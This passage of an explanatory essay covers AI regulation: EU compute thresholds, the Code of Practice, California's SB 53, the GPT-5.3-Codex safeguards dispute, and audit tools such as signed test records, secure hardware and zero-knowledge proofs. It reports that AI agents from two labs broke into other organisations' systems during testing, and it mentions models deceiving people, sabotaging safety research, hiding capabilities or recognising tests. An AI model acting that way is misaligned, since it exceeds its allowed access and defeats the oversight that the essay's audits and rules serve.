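The 6 arises because, for each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when training adjusts it. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives the figures for one large model with downloadable weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them, here 49 billion, for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

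6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

which is 3% below the threshold. Somebody who put all 1.6 trillion parameters into the formula would get 3.2 × 10^26, about 32 times the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula with total parameters, but only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other models, developers count the operations actually performed, so 49 billion is the right figure.

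The 9.7 × 10^24 covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Later training also counts, and about 3% more compute would take the model over the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for an earlier model, R1, on later training. The same share here would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25. But for V4-Pro, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one by training the final model to imitate them. Under the guidelines, a developer need not count the training of the models it distils from. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's legal status could therefore depend on how DeepSeek accounts for the specialists.

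The guidelines also accept any estimate that is accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement, so a model reported at 9.7 × 10^24 could have used 1.26 × 10^25. These details matter only when the total is close to the threshold of 10^25. A program can then compare the two numbers, but people have to decide what to include in the total.

An inspector can check the total against the hardware. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 1.03 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and would investigate a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Outsiders can do much less when a developer publishes neither figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the compute of such models from their benchmark scores. These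 estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models it thought were above the threshold and 22 more that it couldn't rule out.

### Rebutting the presumption

When a developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception. Under the guidelines, it has to show that the model's abilities don't match those of the most advanced models, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its legal duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

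The Commission doesn't exempt a model on the grounds that its safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, make it harmless, since the model would still have the underlying ability. This resembles a capability gate followed by a safeguards gate, because the first result determines which duties apply and the developer can then use its safeguards to meet them.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. The developer of a model above the threshold therefore has to show that the model is an exception, while the Commission has to show that a model below it belongs in the class.

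### Why compute is becoming a weaker indicator

Compute has an advantage over every test discussed so far because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A model also can't lower the figure by recognising that it is being tested. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and Erben and colleagues consider compute the best indicator available before deployment.

The relationship is getting weaker, though. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the estimate for pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Yet DeepSeek says its newer model is only about three to six months behind the best models on reasoning tests. The threshold clearly covers the older, weaker model but may miss the newer one.

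Better algorithms and data explain part of this, by letting developers reach the same ability with less training. Models also gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer, which adds nothing to the training total. Developers can also choose methods that the counting rules treat favourably. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to build models that meet it technically but evade its purpose, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

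They nevertheless recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, because the current one catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the threshold twice a year. That would reduce false alarms and save regulators' time, but it would make misses like DeepSeek-V4-Pro more likely, so the Commission would have to rely more on designation. Catching every model above a fixed level of ability would instead require lowering the threshold as algorithms improved.

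*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The version of the Act dated 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. One merit of keeping an outdated number is that no developer can accuse the Commission of moving the threshold to catch or spare a particular model.

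### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers above the threshold can meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

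Under that chapter, a company must write a safety framework and confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model. For each major risk, it defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company also explains in advance how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and includes a safety margin. It may continue developing the model or release it only if it finds the risks acceptable. The code names four risks that every signatory must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

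These requirements include most parts of an evaluation gate, but the code doesn't set the numbers. A company chooses its own tiers, tests and margins and can update them, although it has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office may know how xAI defines the risk tiers in its June 2026 framework, but the public can't read those definitions and so can't check them.

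### Enforcement in Europe in December 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Commission's first test case concerns the incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

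On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, therefore, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic faced a formal investigation or a fine.

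The main legal doubt is whether the Act covers testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its main training run, and the developer must assess its risks from then on. That reading works fairly well for a model that the company later sells, but less well for the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it. If the lawyers are right, the Act leaves out testing before release, as the release gates did.

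### California makes companies answer for their own words

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they have done so, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

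A California State Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require capability thresholds in each framework, but the law lets each company choose its own. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Applied to the invented gate in the first section, SB 53 would penalize the company for overriding the gate without declaring it, but would let the company amend the gate in almost any way.

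Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this division of labour in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. AI changes so fast that legislators who write detailed rules early may write bad ones, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves risk management to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues also identify choices that California still has to make, including which companies to cover and how detailed a framework must be. The level of detail matters most for gates, because an official can hold a company only to what its framework requires.

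### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a rating that requires safeguards before release.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The dispute concerns safeguards against misalignment, which the framework calls for in models with High cyber capability, in addition to safeguards against misuse by customers. They are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

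OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards weren't required. In the safety report it published with the model, it had written that they apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the report clarified what it had meant. It added that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

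Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, answered that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rule before the release, and that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI's previous model had led public rankings for completing tasks independently, and the company admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy.

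| | If the model lacks long-range autonomy | If it has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's reading | safeguards required | safeguards required |
| OpenAI's reading | not required | safeguards required |

OpenAI therefore loses the dispute if The Midas Project is right about either the wording or the model.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action appears to have become public since, so it remains unresolved who was right.

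### Would a machine-checkable clause have settled it?

Written as code, the two readings differ by a few words:

```
Midas Project:
  if cyber == HIGH:
      require misalignment_safeguards

OpenAI:
  if cyber == HIGH and long_range_autonomy:
      require misalignment_safeguards
```

Either version takes almost no effort to write. If OpenAI had published one of them in 2025, it would have been clear whether autonomy was a condition, and the part of the dispute that OpenAI blamed on ambiguity would not have arisen.

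The value of `long_range_autonomy` would still have been in dispute. OpenAI could have named a proxy test and a pass mark, which would have let a program set the value. That would have settled whether the company followed its rule, which is all a prosecutor needs to know, but not whether the model was autonomous. The public would also want to know how well the test measured autonomy.

The value of `cyber` can also be uncertain. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold but was treating it as High anyway. If it had waited for proof, the Midas Project would have had a weaker case. A clause that says "is High or treated as High" would be clear, but it would impose legal duties on a company for being cautious, which gives companies a reason to be less cautious. One solution is to count a model as High unless the company can show that it isn't,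 so that the duties don't depend on whether the company chooses to be cautious.

A similar argument arose in July, after the Hugging Face incident. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, based on a plain reading of the text and news of what the agents had done. OpenAI had given the models a lower rating, but because the definition contains no number, neither side could show whether that rating was correct.

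### Four conditions for an outside check

Supporters of gates argue that outsiders can audit them, which they can't do with a private judgement. The argument needs four premises:

1. The rule is public and clear enough for someone else to apply.
2. Someone else can rerun the test and get a comparable result.
3. The model that was tested is the one in use.
4. The auditor has enough access to check all this, and no stake in the answer.

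The law has done the most for the premise that the rule is public. SB 53 requires publication, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could start within days of the release because outsiders had the text. The dispute also shows that a published rule can still be unclear.

**A repeatable test.** A second run will rarely give the same score, because models answer partly at random. Suppose a developer reports no completed attacks in 60 attempts on the invented gate, and an auditor then gets two in 60. If the model's true rate hasn't changed, two completed attacks will both fall in the second run about a quarter of the time, so the difference is no evidence of cheating. But the model passes on the first run and fails on the second, so the rule should state in advance how to combine them. If the runs are pooled, two completed attacks in 120 attempts give an upper bound just above 5%, and the model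 is held back.

Reruns also cost money. Sixty attempts at 100 million tokens each use 6 billion tokens, which would cost $60,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. A government can afford that, but a volunteer group probably can't. The group also couldn't run the test properly through an ordinary account, because the gate requires the safeguards to be off.

The deployed model can easily differ from the one tested, often without bad intent. xAI's outside testers had an early version of Grok 4.20, and OpenAI changed GPT-5's personality after publishing the model's scores. A hash of the weights would reveal a change to the model itself. But filters, the system prompt and the tools a model can use also affect its behaviour, so the developer would have to hash the whole configuration. Customers of a closed model can't compute either hash.

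**Access and independence.** Private auditors depend on the company's permission. Anthropic, for example, gave METR access but kept most of the key evidence from readers. A regulator can demand documents, as the AI Office did when those supplied voluntarily fell short, but it may lack the experts to interpret them. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the field of outside evaluators is still developing and may use inconsistent methods. There are few specialists, and they change employers. Since *Trust but Verify* was written, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has gone to work for the Californian office that receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves don't discredit the report, but an auditor would need rules on them.

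Access is the hardest of the four to obtain, because a company has good reasons to protect its weights and its dangerous test questions. Cryptography can reduce how much an auditor needs to see.

### From hashes to zero-knowledge proofs

The easiest aid to use is a hash commitment, the published hash of a test and pass mark described in the first section. If the hidden content is short, the developer has to add a long random string before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could discover a whole-number pass mark from 0 to 100 by hashing all 101 possibilities and looking for a match.

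To produce a signed test record, the test server writes down the score, the time, and the hashes of the model, test and settings after each run, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the server signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. If the server adds every record to a public log that nobody can edit, a company can't secretly run a test ten times and publish only the best score. This costs almost nothing. But the signature shows only who reported the score, and a dishonest operator can sign a false score or run tests on a different server.

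Secure hardware deals with the dishonest operator. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't normally read or change:

1. The auditor and developer agree on the test program and publish its hash.
2. The chip loads the program and the encrypted model, and computes a hash of each.
3. It runs the test and signs the score together with both hashes, using a key built in by the manufacturer.
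4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

The test keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and can also keep the questions hidden from the developer. If the servers that answer customers produce the same kind of signed statement, a customer can also check that the tested model is the one in use. A 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips put the slowdown below 7% for typical language-model queries, which a developer could easily accept. However, in October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a machine's memory hardware could extract the keys and forge such statements. An AI company has that access to its own servers, so an auditor would want the test to run at a site the company doesn't control.

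A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. It shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about the secret numbers in it. The developer commits to its weights with a hash, runs the model and attaches a proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it is slow. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

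At that speed, one processor would need about three days to prove the answers to a 299-prompt safety test, which is tolerable. But if each proof covered 2,000 tokens, one attempt at an agent test that used 100 million tokens would take 50,000 proofs, or about 17 months. Newer systems may be faster, and a developer can use many processors at once or prove a random sample of steps. For now, secure hardware is more practical for long tests, and zero-knowledge proofs suit short tests where the parties distrust each other most.

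All these methods protect the second and third premises. None would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because both sides accepted that OpenAI had run its tests but disagreed about what the rule meant. The methods also can't show that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability, though they can fix the settings for experts to judge.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

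Auditors also need a shared way to measure severity. OpenAI reported that outside testers had found no serious jailbreak of Astra, but another developer could mean something different by "serious". In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a severity scale. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how broad it is and how easy it is to deploy. It is modeled on CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

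The separate ratings are useful because jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock and how hard they are to use. One might unlock every forbidden topic but take an expert forty hours to set up, while another might work for only a single question but be easy for anyone to copy from a website. A count of successful jailbreaks treats them alike. With a shared scale, a gate could require that outside attackers find nothing above a stated severity in 500 hours, and readers could compare that requirement across companies.

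Such a scale has limits as a pass mark. Combining several ratings into one total requires a judgement about how much ease of use matters compared with capability, and that weighting could decide whether a model passes. Analysts also often give the same software flaw different CVSS scores. The gate should name an outside grader, since a developer has a reason to grade jailbreaks of its own model low. It should also specify the version of the scale, since the companies that drew it up can revise it.

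### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

If the law forbids a company from breaking its promises, its lawyers will prefer vague ones, because it is hard to prove that a vague promise was broken. On this view, SB 53 could lead companies to drop the numbers that made their voluntary frameworks worth reading.

Several events in 2026 fit that prediction. xAI removed both of its pass marks in June, six months after the law took effect, and gave no reason. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February and put its most specific new goals in a nonbinding roadmap. OpenAI defended itself in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by saying its wording was ambiguous, which suggests that ambiguity can help a company accused of a breach.

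The timing of other changes suggests otherwise. Frameworks were already vague before any law enforced them, as Stelling and colleagues found in 2025. When xAI revised its framework in December 2025 specifically to comply with California's law, it kept both numbers. OpenAI apparently hasn't softened its framework since the Midas Project's complaint, and Anthropic's stated reasons for ending its pause had nothing to do with SB 53.

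SB 53's penalties are also small. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the law fully covers, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine is at least fifteen times as large. Fear of fines should therefore produce more vagueness in Europe than in California, unless lawsuits and bad publicity matter more to companies than fines. Nobody has tested this. Researchers could grade the 2026 frameworks against Stelling and colleagues' criteria and compare companies covered by the laws with those that aren't. With about a dozen companies, though, only a large difference would show up.

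The evidence so far suggests that legal force is at most one cause of vague wording, alongside competition and scientific uncertainty, but it is one that legislators can address. The Midas Project's founder told Nolan that under SB 53 a company has only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". A law that lets companies choose their own plans could also set a minimum level of detail, as the EU code does by calling for measurable tiers. California could require each threshold to name a test, a result and a consequence, and let the company set the values. The company could still choose a lenient value, but it would have to publish and defend it.
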